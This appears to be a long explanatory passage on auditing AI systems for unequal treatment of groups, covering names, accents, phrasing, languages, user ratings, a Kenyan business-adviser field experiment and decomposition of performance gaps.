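Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI tested a much fainter cue, the user's name, on much more realistic requests. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time of the study it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. The team took 1.1 million opening messages that subscribers had sent up to early January 2024 and generated new replies to them as if the user had a different name. The names were typical of men or women and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people. The team used only opening messages because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

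Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, scored the replies on nine criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Using a model as the grader also meant that fewer people had to read private conversations. For a random sample of English chats answered by GPT-4o mini, the scores did not differ significantly between men's and women's names or between racial groups.

The grader also looked for pairs of replies that would reinforce a harmful stereotype. One user had asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT chooses between these meanings by the toss of a coin, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get teaching projects and the man engineering projects, which looks like bias. In another quarter it will be the other way round. The team therefore calculated a net rate:

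net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

In the coin-toss example, the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0, as it should be. In the real data, the net rate for gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on random chats for all the newer models. The rate was highest for requests to write a story, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%.

A model is an imperfect grader. When the team told GPT-4o which reply had gone to which group, it labeled almost every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so even after the team swapped the group labels. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. The team then compared the model's ratings with the average ratings of people recruited through an online platform. The correlation (1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none) was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but only 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names and 0.34 for Hispanic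 and white names. It was 0.48 for judging which reply used simpler language.

That comparison with human ratings did not cover accuracy. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini come from the same developer and probably make some of the same factual errors, and a grader that makes the same error as the model it grades will mark that error as correct. Exam questions with an answer key don't have this problem.

An average over random chats can also hide a gap in one kind of request. Suppose 1% of chats are about pay, and in those chats alone a chatbot's replies to women are one point worse on a ten-point scale than its replies to men. The average gap across all chats is then 0.01 points.

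The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) describes a test of five models, including ChatGPT, with user profiles that had identical qualifications. The models consistently advised women to ask for lower salaries than men. A grader that reads one reply at a time might find each suggested salary reasonable and miss the difference, although a woman who follows the advice may lose money.

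A team led by Stanford researchers had four models comment on 600 essays by middle school students, and then comment again with added details such as the writer's race, gender or motivation. The models gave girls more praise and less constructive criticism (WIA Report, *Study Finds AI Models Give Girls More Praise and Less Constructive Criticism*, 2026). An evaluation of the comments that rewards politeness might favor the ones girls received, even though they offer less help with the next draft.

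OpenAI's result is compatible with the study that used biographies, because a first name reveals far less than a paragraph about someone's schooling. The OpenAI team supplied names in two ways. In one, it also told the model that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. In the other, ChatGPT's memory feature supplied the name, and the rates of harmful stereotypes were about twice as high, though still low. The size of an effect therefore depends on how the model receives information about the user, so an audit should supply that information the same way the product does.

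### Spoken questions in different accents

People who speak to a chatbot reveal their accent even if they withhold their name. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) tested two speech-to-speech models, which take spoken input and reply aloud. A speech synthesiser read 120 short texts in 24 voices that varied by gender, age and accent, and in four speaking styles, for a total of 11,520 trials per model. Each text came with a comprehension question, and the table shows how often the models answered correctly.

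| Accent | OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 | Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The largest gap was between the Mandarin and General American accents, at 5.7 percentage points for OpenAI's model and 4.8 for Google's. Both models made about 1.9 times as many errors with the Mandarin accent. The gaps between age groups were 3.2 and 2.5 points.

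The words were identical, so grammar and vocabulary cannot explain these gaps. The main weakness is that a single Google speech synthesiser produced all the voices. Shamsaie and Modarressi point out that OpenAI's model had the larger gap, so the result cannot simply reflect how well Google's model handles Google's synthesiser. But if the synthesiser produces unnatural or unclear speech when it imitates a Mandarin accent, both models would make more mistakes, and the gap would be weak evidence about real speakers.

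Unclear speech is a less likely explanation because the researchers ran the clips through transcription software and re-made the 3.1% in which it got more than 5% of the words wrong. In texts of 8 to 25 words, that limit allows one error at most, so nearly all the accented clips were clear enough for at least one program to transcribe. This check may also have made the test too easy, because real speakers can't keep re-recording themselves until the software transcribes them correctly.

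The researchers also measured how much the content and sound of the replies changed with the voice. For OpenAI's model, changing only the voice altered the replies 23% as much as changing the text did, after subtracting random variation. For Google's model, the figure was 19%. A model whose replies depended only on the words would score zero. A different reply is not necessarily worse, so the comprehension scores are better evidence of poor service.

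Studies with real voices also find effects of accent. In *VIBE* (2026), accent changed replies most when the models gave advice and least when they reviewed candidates. The same pattern appeared in a second collection of recordings, with different first languages and sentences, and the models ranked in a similar order from most to least affected, though that collection had only 24 speakers. The measure was again how much the replies changed, not how good they were.

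*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* tested nine models on spoken multiple-choice questions. The speaker's gender made little difference, but the language of the question and the order of the answer options made a large difference. Most of the speech was synthetic, but cloned voices produced similar patterns. The speed of the speech affected the results more than its volume did.

A model that changes its answer when the answer options are reordered may also change its answer between two voices for reasons unrelated to accent. An evaluator therefore has to measure how often answers change when the same voice repeats the question. Only a difference beyond that level can count as an effect of accent.

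Someone speaking a second language may pause, start again or choose an unusual word. The synthesiser read finished English sentences without hesitation, so even a perfect imitation of an accent would have left these features out. Recordings of real people asking their own questions would include them, but the questions would no longer be identical.

### Requests phrased as women more often phrase them

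In a typed conversation, a chatbot can usually learn more about a person from their wording than from their name. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) tested whether the wording matters. The Johns Hopkins University researchers took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways.

The first version contained features that linguists have found more often in women's English, such as hedges ("maybe", "I think"), questions added to the end of a sentence ("isn't it?"), "we" and "our", and adjectives like "lovely". The second was more direct and used "I" and "my". In one pair, both requests were for an email about a mid-year review, but one said "Compose an email" and the other "Let's compose an email together". The researchers kept the task the same but changed the wording, so this is not strictly a same-input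 test. Human judges agreed that 57 of 60 rewritten requests were for the same thing as the originals.

The team gave both versions to GPT-4 and to older, mostly small versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The wording associated with women generally led to replies that used shorter words and were easier to read, most clearly for emails and job applications. The replies were also less formal in all three kinds of document, but they sounded just as polite and confident. *When 'I think' costs you*, an article in Canadian HR Reporter (Dobson, 2026), reports that adding a man's or woman's name had almost no effect. A chatbot could therefore pass a name-based test like OpenAI's and still respond differently to the way women tend to write.

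Van Koevering and Field tested whether the models were simply copying the tone of the request. For emails, the formality of the request explained only 3.7% of the variation in the formality of the reply, so they concluded that copying could not account for the difference.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because most of the variation between replies comes from the tasks. Suppose copying makes replies to the direct version 4 points more formal on average, and nothing else contributes to the gap between the two versions. Suppose also that the replies within each version have a standard deviation of 10 points, because some emails are more formal than others. Copying then explains the entire gap, but only 2² / (2² + 10²), or about 4%, of the variation among all the replies. We would therefore expect a low percentage whether or not the models were copying.

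The size of the effect on real women is also unclear. The rewritten requests contained many features that are uncommon in practice. In one collection of real prompts the researchers examined, hedges had a frequency of about 5% and tag questions less than 1%. Many men hedge too. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of women's requests and 20% of men's contain a hedge, and that hedging makes a reply 10 points less formal whatever the user's gender. Replies to women would then be only one point less formal on average than replies to men.

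### Whether a less formal reply is a worse one

A less formal reply could be poor service or a sensible response to the user. Someone who writes "let's" may want a relaxed answer. Short words and readable sentences are also good in a workplace email, so a higher readability score could just as easily mean a better reply. In the example about the mid-year review, the reply to "Let's compose an email together" began by saying that the chatbot would be happy to help. That opening makes the whole reply less formal, but it isn't part of the email the user would send.

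Matching the user's tone is reasonable when the chatbot is talking to the user. But a job application is read by an employer, and the right tone for it doesn't depend on how the applicant talks to a chatbot. A less polished letter could keep the applicant from getting an interview. Van Koevering has said that some of the replies were so bad that it was hard to believe a model would suggest them, but the study mainly measured the replies' style, not whether they would succeed. Hiring managers could settle the question by rating both letters without seeing the requests.

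Computer code allows a clearer test, because researchers can check whether a program works. For *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) collected real coding conversations from 15 men and 13 women. The women used more hedges and personal pronouns, though both groups often made indirect requests. In a second study, 59 people solved set programming tasks with a chatbot of their choice. The researchers gave one task as an audio recording so that participants had to describe it in their own words.

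Despite the difference in wording, the resulting programs passed the tests about equally often for men and women, and the quality of the code was similar. The study had only 97 submissions, so it could not rule out a modest gap.

Other kinds of wording seem to affect whether an answer is right. Researchers at Amazon found that people write to chatbots less politely and with worse grammar than to human agents, and that informal language makes the answers less accurate, according to New Scientist (2025). Even if a chatbot should match a user's tone, its answers to informal questions should be just as accurate. If one group writes more informally than another, its members will get worse answers even from a chatbot that doesn't use any information about who they are.

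### Election questions in English and Spanish

The rules for voting in Arizona are the same whichever language a voter speaks, so a complete answer about them contains the same facts in English and Spanish. This makes elections a good subject for comparing chatbots' answers across languages. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research organisation, ran such a comparison in June 2026, and *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports the results.

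For each of ten US states, the team wrote 15 questions an ordinary voter might ask, on matters such as registration, deadlines and postal voting. It put the questions to six chatbots in English and Spanish, with web search turned on, and got 900 answers in each language. Analysts compared each answer with a reference that listed everything a voter would need to know. They judged 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, but only 55% of the Spanish ones. Outdated or false information appeared in 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish ones.

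| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Change in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points lower |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than 20 points lower |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points lower |
| Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 points lower |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 61% | 23 points lower |

Nearly two-thirds of the overall drop came from incomplete answers. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, but they more often left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot. Literal translation also caused confusion, for example between polling places and county election offices. When asked whether one can vote by mail in a given state, the chatbots gave a complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish.

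The team also tested false claims about past elections and disputed procedures. The chatbots rejected these claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, so language made almost no difference. A chatbot can therefore do worse in Spanish on one kind of question without doing worse on every kind.

The chatbots may have done worse in Spanish partly because they searched the web less often. When they answered ordinary questions without citing a source, only a third of the answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. In the part of the test with false claims, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of the English ones. If the chatbots also searched less often for ordinary questions in Spanish, they would have relied more on memory. The team could check this by comparing only answers for which the chatbot had searched the web. This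 would help find the cause, but voters would still face the 16-point gap.

This gap comes largely from the systems themselves. The chatbots gave better answers in English, so they had access to the information, and a model can read an English page and answer in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues advise developers to treat the language gap as a separate problem rather than wait for general improvements to close it.

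The overall difference is too large to be due to chance, but the figures for individual models are less certain. The team asked each question only once, and GPT-5.5's drop of 7 points is based on 150 questions per language. The team tested Meta's model through its consumer chatbot and the others through developer interfaces, so comparisons with Meta's model are unreliable. The team also picked states with recent legal changes or disputes, where outdated answers are more likely. That probably lowered the scores in both languages.

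Judging whether an answer is complete also takes some discretion, and the analysts could see which language they were reading. They rechecked 25 questions on which the English and Spanish ratings differed most by comparing the answers side by side. This was a sensible check, but it could not reveal whether they had been consistently too lenient in one language.

### Translated exam questions

Most comparisons between languages use exam questions, because these are easy to mark. The questions are usually written in English and then translated, and translation errors can create a gap by themselves. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of properly worded four-option questions in both English and Swahili, but bad translation has made 6% of the Swahili questions meaningless. It can only guess at those, and will get about a quarter of them right. Its Swahili score will then be 0.94 × 80% +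 0.06 × 25%, or 76.7%, and the 3.3-point gap will be due entirely to the translation.

A translation can also be understandable but so literal that it sounds unnatural. A model may then do worse than it would on a question written by a native speaker. Training the model on more Swahili will not fix either problem, but having native speakers correct the questions might.

Test results also depend on what the questions are about. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in English, includes American law and history. *Global MMLU* (2024), by Singh, Romanou and colleagues, presents a version in 42 languages, with translations improved by people in some of them. Human reviewers checked a sample of the questions and found that about 28% required knowledge specific to a culture. Of those that required geographical knowledge, 85% concerned North America or Europe. Models ranked differently on the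 culturally specific questions than on the others.

A model that answers questions about the US Constitution equally well in English and Swahili passes a same-input test, but it may answer questions about Kenya's constitution poorly. The Spanish election questions have a milder form of this problem because they were the same as the English ones. Spanish-speaking voters might more often want to know about bilingual ballots or registering to vote after becoming a citizen.

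Evaluators can instead ask speakers of each language to write the questions they would ask a chatbot. This tests chatbots on what people need, but loses the advantage of identical requests.

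## Chatbots with real users: ratings and results by group

When people ask a chatbot their own questions, an evaluator needs to know whether the answers helped them. The evaluator can ask them to rate the answers or find out what happened after they acted on them, which takes longer and costs more.

### Two large rating studies

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models in late 2023. The participants came from 75 countries, although nearly half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and all of them spoke English. The team recruited them through Prolific, a company that finds people for paid online studies, and asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community.

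Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model.

For the US and UK samples, Prolific matched participants to simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The match was fairly good in the UK, but the US sample had too many white, middle-aged people. The team tried to correct this by selecting a subset closer to the census, but this could not make up for groups missing from the original sample, which had no Asian women aged 45 to 54.

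The subjects people raised varied somewhat by age and gender. Older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men. Preferences for models also varied by region. Mistral 7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and a small version of Meta's Llama ranked seven places lower among those from Asia.

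These regional shifts may be mostly chance. Only about 120 participants were born in Africa (three-quarters of them in South Africa) and about 110 in Asia. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset, the results were very noisy.

The second study, HUMAINE, is Prolific's own and has far more participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on 23,404 people in the US and the UK, recruited in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two unnamed models side by side, sending every message to both. After at least three messages, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie, first on each of four qualities, including communication style and trust, and then overall.

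The study covered 28 models. The data have since grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026).

To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers used a statistical model in which the chance that a participant prefers model A to model B is:

P(A) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here η is A's advantage over B for that participant, and ν sets how common ties are. If η is 0 and ν is 0.22, each model wins 45% of the time and 10% of comparisons end in a tie. If η rises to 0.3, A wins 58% of the time and B wins 32%. The advantage η combines the difference in the two models' general skill with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics.

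The researchers then weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the population. Suppose a model's adjustment is +0.3 among people under 35, 0 among the middle-aged and −0.3 among people over 55. If 30% of the population is under 35 and 40% is over 55, the model's overall skill changes by 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.03, leaving aside a scaling factor. This corrects for having too many or too few older people in the sample. But older people who do paid studies online are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age, and weighting can't correct for that.

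Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. Participants' preferences differed more by age than by any other factor studied. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the same age groups in the UK, it came second and tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so a small difference in preferences could move one of them several places. The study did not compare men and women.

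### Why a rating gap is not yet a performance gap

Petrova and colleagues call the differences between age groups "performance gaps", but their comparisons between pairs of models can't show that a group gets poor service. If all 28 models served people over 55 equally badly, older participants would still choose the better of two poor answers, and their ranking of the models could match everyone else's. The statistical model couldn't detect the problem either, because it fixes the models' general skills so that they add up to zero. The HUMAINE results are still good evidence that younger and older people prefer different chatbots, which is useful to a company choosing one for its customers.

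PRISM's scores show how highly people rate a model, so in principle one could compare the average scores that two groups give. But a lower average could be another composition effect, caused by the questions a group asks. In PRISM, the model Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects and less well when people could ask about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. A group that mostly argues about politics would therefore tend to give Zephyr higher scores than a group that mostly asks for recipes.

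People may also want different answers to the same question. Some PRISM participants sent almost identical messages, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked. Their preferences still differed. A believer may give a carefully neutral answer a low score without having found an error in it.

Such disagreements still matter when someone has to choose one model for everyone. Kirk and colleagues simulated this choice by picking the model that different sets of participants rated highest on average. The choice made by 100 white Americans seemed to leave the US sample as a whole slightly happier than the choice made by a representative set of 100 Americans, but it left the non-white participants worse off.

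### Testing whether groups use the scale differently

Groups can also differ in what they mean by a score. Test designers call a version of this problem differential item functioning. It occurs when people from different groups who are equally good at a subject have different chances of getting a particular question right. For example, a maths problem about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never watched cricket. In a satisfaction survey, the equivalent is that people from different groups rate an equally good experience differently, for example because some keep "Perfect" for something extraordinary while others use it whenever nothing went wrong.

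An evaluator can look for this by asking everyone to rate a few fixed sample conversations as well as their own. Survey researchers use the same trick with short invented stories, known as anchoring vignettes. Suppose that two groups give these average scores:

| What people rated | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sample conversation | 30 | 30 |
| Fair sample conversation | 60 | 50 |
| Good sample conversation | 90 | 70 |
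| Their own conversations | 75 | 60 |

Group B rates its own conversations at 60, 15 points below group A's rating of its own. But B also gives lower scores than A to the fair and good samples, which were the same for everyone. B's 60 is halfway between its scores for those two samples, just as A's 75 is halfway between A's scores for them. The whole gap therefore comes from the way B uses the scale. If B had rated its own conversations at 50, that would correspond to 60 on A's scale, and a 15-point gap would remain after the correction.

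The correction can also reveal a gap that doesn't show in the raw scores. People who are used to bad service may rate a mediocre chatbot generously, and they would probably rate the samples generously too.

The method works only if both groups consider each sample equally good. A recipe that leaves out an ingredient is a safer choice than a conversation about religion, where a difference in scores could reflect beliefs rather than use of the scale. Participants in PRISM and HUMAINE chose their own topics, so there was no common set of conversations to check against. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are hard to compare between people.

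Asking people to choose between two answers avoids the slider but doesn't entirely remove the problem. In HUMAINE, people over 55 declared an overall tie in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for people under 35. Older people may see less difference between chatbots or may be more reluctant to name a winner. Reluctance alone can't explain the difference, because ties on communication style were about equally common at every age (17% to 20%), while ties on how well the models did the task rose from 32% among the youngest to 39% among the oldest. Showing both age groups the same pairs of conversations would be a better test.

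### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

Even a perfectly calibrated rating only records what people think of an answer when they get it. Business advice can sound sensible and still lose money for the people who follow it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, measured the results of such advice in a 2023 field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, who ran farms, clothes shops, food stalls, internet cafés and other small businesses.

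The researchers gave 322 randomly chosen participants an AI adviser on WhatsApp, based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 318 got links to standard business training guides, which people seldom use. Every participant reported revenue and profit in three surveys before the experiment, and 97% completed all four surveys afterwards. The researchers combined these figures into one performance index and classed businesses that started below the median as weaker and those that started above it as stronger.

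On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. Among the weaker businesses, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it, while among the stronger ones, they did more than 15% better. The evidence of harm is firmer than the evidence of benefit. After the researchers corrected for testing several results at once, the p-value was 0.02 for the weaker businesses and 0.09 for the stronger ones. The difference between the two effects was also significant (p = 0.02). The effect did not differ significantly by the owner's gender or by whether the owner already used ChatGPT every week.

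The obvious suspicion is that the weaker owners asked worse questions. A version of the paper from February 2024 did blame their questions, on the grounds that they had asked for help with harder problems. Later versions dropped this explanation, and the message logs give it little support:

| | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of messages to the adviser | 9 | 8 |
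| Average words per question | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Average words per answer | 168 | 166 |
| Owners without the adviser who reported using discounts or advertising | 41% | 55% |
| Change in that share with the adviser | 12 points higher | 5 points lower (not significant) |

The questions and advice also covered broadly similar subjects, but the owners acted on different suggestions. The adviser usually offered three to five suggestions at a time, and a typical user received about 15 in total. Weaker owners followed the generic ones, cutting prices and buying advertising, which can reduce income or raise costs. Stronger owners more often found suggestions that suited their own business, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another source of power during blackouts, according to a 2024 working paper by the same team.

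This explanation is plausible but less certain than the result itself. Because the researchers assigned the adviser at random, they can be confident that it caused the harm. But they didn't randomize the advice it gave, so nobody knows whether the discounts were responsible. The table also shows that, without the adviser, the stronger businesses used discounts or advertising more than the weaker ones did, so these methods can't be bad for every business. Perhaps a shop with healthy profits can afford a price cut that would hurt a struggling one. Researchers could test this by randomly varying whether the adviser is allowed to suggest discounts.

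A company that tracked only use of the adviser would have missed all of this. The weaker owners sent slightly more messages than the stronger ones, so they would have appeared satisfied if judged by message counts, a measure similar to clicks and reading time in web search.

### Faulty tool or unskilled users?

David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access." On this view, the adviser worked, but the weaker owners lacked the judgement to use it. The view has some merit, since a chess book can be sound and still help a good player more than a beginner.

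Advice doesn't normally leave beginners worse off, but the weaker owners would have been better off without the adviser, even though it was meant for them. Otis and colleagues published the adviser's instructions, which were to guide "Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources" and give them easy, practical strategies. The researchers had also shown the owners how to describe their business in detail and warned them that the advice might be wrong, but it is unreasonable to rely on people who need advice to know which advice is bad.

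Whether the software is at fault depends partly on whether a better version could have prevented the harm. The adviser could ask about profit margins before recommending a discount, or explain when each suggestion is likely to backfire. Researchers could test this version by giving it to half of a new group of weaker owners and giving the other half the original. If the harm disappeared with the new version, the original design was at fault, however inexperienced its users were. If it didn't, the owners may need something software can't easily supply. Holtz mentions some evidence that human coaches can help.

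The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that gives good answers only to people who know how to ask. Users may need some skill in asking, since no adviser can take account of a drought that the farmer never mentions. But a chatbot can ask about drought, and if a follow-up question would have produced a good answer, it makes little sense to blame the user for not volunteering the information.

### What people do to make speech software work

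Some users learn the skill a system requires, which can make the system look fairer than it is. In *I Don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Participants sent in videos and answered questions about what had gone wrong and how they felt about it. Twenty-eight said they changed the way they spoke to get better results, for example by avoiding slang or speaking more clearly than they would to a person. Just over half of those 28 agreed that they had to do this because the technology did not understand people of their race.

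The figure of 28 out of 30 doesn't measure how common this is among African Americans, because the researchers chose people who had experienced errors and believed that the way they spoke was the reason. The study also had no comparison group, and many white users repeat themselves to their phones too. Mengesha and colleagues say that some problems, such as calling the wrong contact, may be just as frequent for other people.

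*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026), a larger survey, found similar habits among 215 speakers of less widely represented kinds of American English, including Black residents of Atlanta, French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean Hispanic people in Miami Beach and Native Americans in Tucson. When a device failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves. The three sites other than Atlanta used a more detailed questionnaire, and there 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 60% changed their words. One Gulf Coast participant said of using Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it".

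Half of the participants, and 80% of those in Tucson, also said that they stopped using the technology when it failed. Liang and Wassink interpret this as giving it up completely. But everyone they recruited reported using voice technology regularly, so many people probably meant that they gave up on the task at hand and typed instead. There were only 25 participants in Tucson, and this study had no comparison group either, so it is better evidence of what people do when the technology fails than of how much groups differ.

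Satisfaction ratings can miss this effort because people who blame themselves may not rate the software lower. A Navajo speaker in Tucson said that when a device failed, they always thought "what am I doing wrong", never that the device needed fixing.

Error rates can also miss a gap between users. Suppose a dictation program gets 20% of a woman's words wrong when she talks as she does at home, and 8% wrong when she slows down and puts on a different accent. Her neighbour has an error rate of 8% without changing how they speak. If she always uses her careful voice for dictation, the company's recordings will show the same error rate for both of them, even though she has to make up the 12-point difference herself every time she uses the program.

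This affects how reliable different kinds of test recordings are. Koenecke and colleagues used interviews between people in their 2020 study, so the speakers had no reason to adapt to a machine. The Fair-Speech recordings consist of commands for a voice assistant, and some speakers may have used the voice they have learned to use with machines. If so, those recordings understate the gap in ordinary speech, though they may fairly represent the speech the software receives in daily use.

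An evaluator could measure this hidden effort by recording the same people chatting with a friend and giving instructions to a device, then having them read the same sentences in both voices. If switching to the careful voice they use with devices lowered the error rate much more for one group than for another, that group would be doing more to make itself understood.

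## How much of a gap belongs to the system

Researchers measured a gap in nearly all of these cases, and nearly every gap had a possible cause outside the system. The table compares the main rival explanations and how well the evidence supports each one.

| Case | What researchers measured | Rival explanation | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, by age | Clicks, reading time and reworded queries | Older people search for other things and read more slowly | Comparing like queries left only a small gap; nobody separated reading speed from satisfaction |
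| Speech recognition, Black and white speakers | Share of words wrong | Different wording; old tape recordings | A gap remained on identical phrases, and tape could not explain errors on digital recordings |
| Speech recognition, men and women | Share of words wrong, with contradictory results | Few speakers; unequal ethnic mix | Matching removed the overall gap in one dataset, but the matched groups were small |
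| Gender classification of faces | Wrong labels for darker-skinned women | These faces are harder to classify | Later versions removed most of the gap on the same photographs |
| Police face searches | False matches | Some groups' faces are harder to tell apart | Another company's program made no errors on the same photographs at some thresholds |
| Exam software | One student's logins | Glasses, lighting or a poor connection | Fifteen logins were too few to settle it |
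| Chest X-rays, Black and white patients | Missed disease | Differences in age and disease frequency; wrong labels | Matching removed most of the gap for "no finding" but not for fluid around the lungs; the labels remain in doubt |
| Chatbots, same request | Correct answers after a change of biography, accent or language | Groups ask different things | The design ruled this out, but the biographies and many of the voices were artificial |
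| Chatbots, ratings | Preferences by age | Different topics and tastes | Nothing ruled it out, because people chose their own topics |
| Business adviser in Kenya | Revenue and profit | The weaker businesses would have struggled anyway | Random assignment ruled this out |

Rival explanations were weakest where researchers controlled the comparison, as in Kenya. The Bing auditors could only observe people, so they had to adjust for every difference they could think of, without knowing whether they had missed one.

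Testing a better system can settle some disputes that adjustment cannot, as the retest of gender classification did. The retest doesn't show whether the companies could have done as well a year earlier, or what that would have cost. If no better system exists, the task may be too hard for any software, or nobody may have tried to build one.

### Splitting one gap into two parts

Decomposition is the standard method for working out how much each of several causes contributes to a gap. It splits the difference between two groups' averages into a part due to differences in the groups' characteristics and a part due to differences in how the system treats them.

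The imaginary system succeeded on 84% of group A's requests and 72% of group B's, a gap that arose only because B made more hard requests. If the system also performed worse on B's hard requests, succeeding on 50% of them instead of 60%, group B's overall rate would be 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%, and the gap would grow from 12 points to 18.

To split those 18 points, an evaluator calculates a hypothetical success rate by combining one group's mix of requests with the other group's success rates. The table shows the two ways to do this.

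| | A's mix (80% easy) | B's mix (40% easy) |
|---|---|---|
| A's success rates (90% and 60%) | 84% | 72% |
| B's success rates (90% and 50%) | 82% | 66% |

The real groups are in the top left and bottom right corners. Going from the first to the second through the top right corner changes the mix first, which lowers the rate from 84% to 72%, so the mix accounts for 12 points. Changing the treatment then lowers the rate to 66%, so treatment accounts for 6. Going through the bottom left corner changes the treatment first, which lowers the rate from 84% to 82%, so treatment accounts for only 2 points. Changing the mix then lowers the rate to 66%, so the mix accounts for 16.

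With any number of kinds of request, the version that gives 12 and 6 is:

gap = Σ (a − b) p + Σ b (p − q)

Here a and b are the fractions of group A's and group B's requests that are of a given kind, p and q are the system's success rates on that kind for A and B, and Σ means the sum over all kinds. In the example, the mix part is 0.4 × 90% − 0.4 × 60% = 12 points, and the treatment part is 0.6 × 10% = 6 points. The other version uses q instead of p in the mix part and a instead of b in the treatment part, so the mix part is 0.4 × 90% − 0.4 × 50% = 16 points and the treatment part is 0.2 × 10% = 2 points.

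The two versions attribute 4 points of the gap to different causes. Out of every 100 requests, group B makes 40 more hard ones than group A, and the system's failure rate on hard requests is 10 percentage points higher for B, which adds four failures among those 40. These four would disappear if B made no more hard requests than A, or if the system treated B as it treats A. Both causes are necessary, so there is no arithmetical basis for assigning the failures to only one of them.

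Someone deciding whether to repair the system should use the figure of 6 points, because B's success rate would rise from 66% to 72% if the system handled B's hard requests as well as A's. The figure of 2 points is how much A's success rate would fall if the system treated A as badly as B, which people seldom want to know.

Economists have used this method, called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, since the 1970s to study wage gaps, such as the one between men and women. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out that explaining a gap in a model's performance is a similar problem. Economists call the part due to the groups' characteristics "explained" and the rest "unexplained". These names can mislead because the unexplained part includes the effects of everything the evaluator failed to record. If B's hard requests are harder than A's, for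 example, some of the 6 points come from the requests after all.

### When the two answers contradict each other

In the example, the mix and the treatment each hurt group B under both versions, but this is not always so. Suppose that a chatbot correctly answers 90% of group A's short questions and 60% of its long ones, but 60% of group B's short questions and 90% of its long ones. Short questions make up 80% of A's questions and 40% of B's, so the chatbot's overall accuracy is 84% for A and 78% for B.

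If an evaluator uses A's success rates, B's longer questions lower its overall success rate by 12 points, and the chatbot's treatment of B raises it by 6. If the evaluator uses B's success rates, the longer questions raise B's overall rate by 12 points, and the treatment lowers it by 18. Two evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which group the chatbot favours, using the same data and making no arithmetic errors.

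Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, showed that such reversals occur in real data. They studied deaths in intensive care, using measurements from admission such as temperature and blood pressure. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, although that difference could be due to chance. With women as the reference group, the men's measurements accounted for 2.1 of those points. With men as the reference group, the same measurements seemed to lower the men's death rate by 0.7 points, a figure too small to distinguish from zero. A doctor who saw only the first result would ask why men arrive sicker, while one who saw only the second would examine the men's care.

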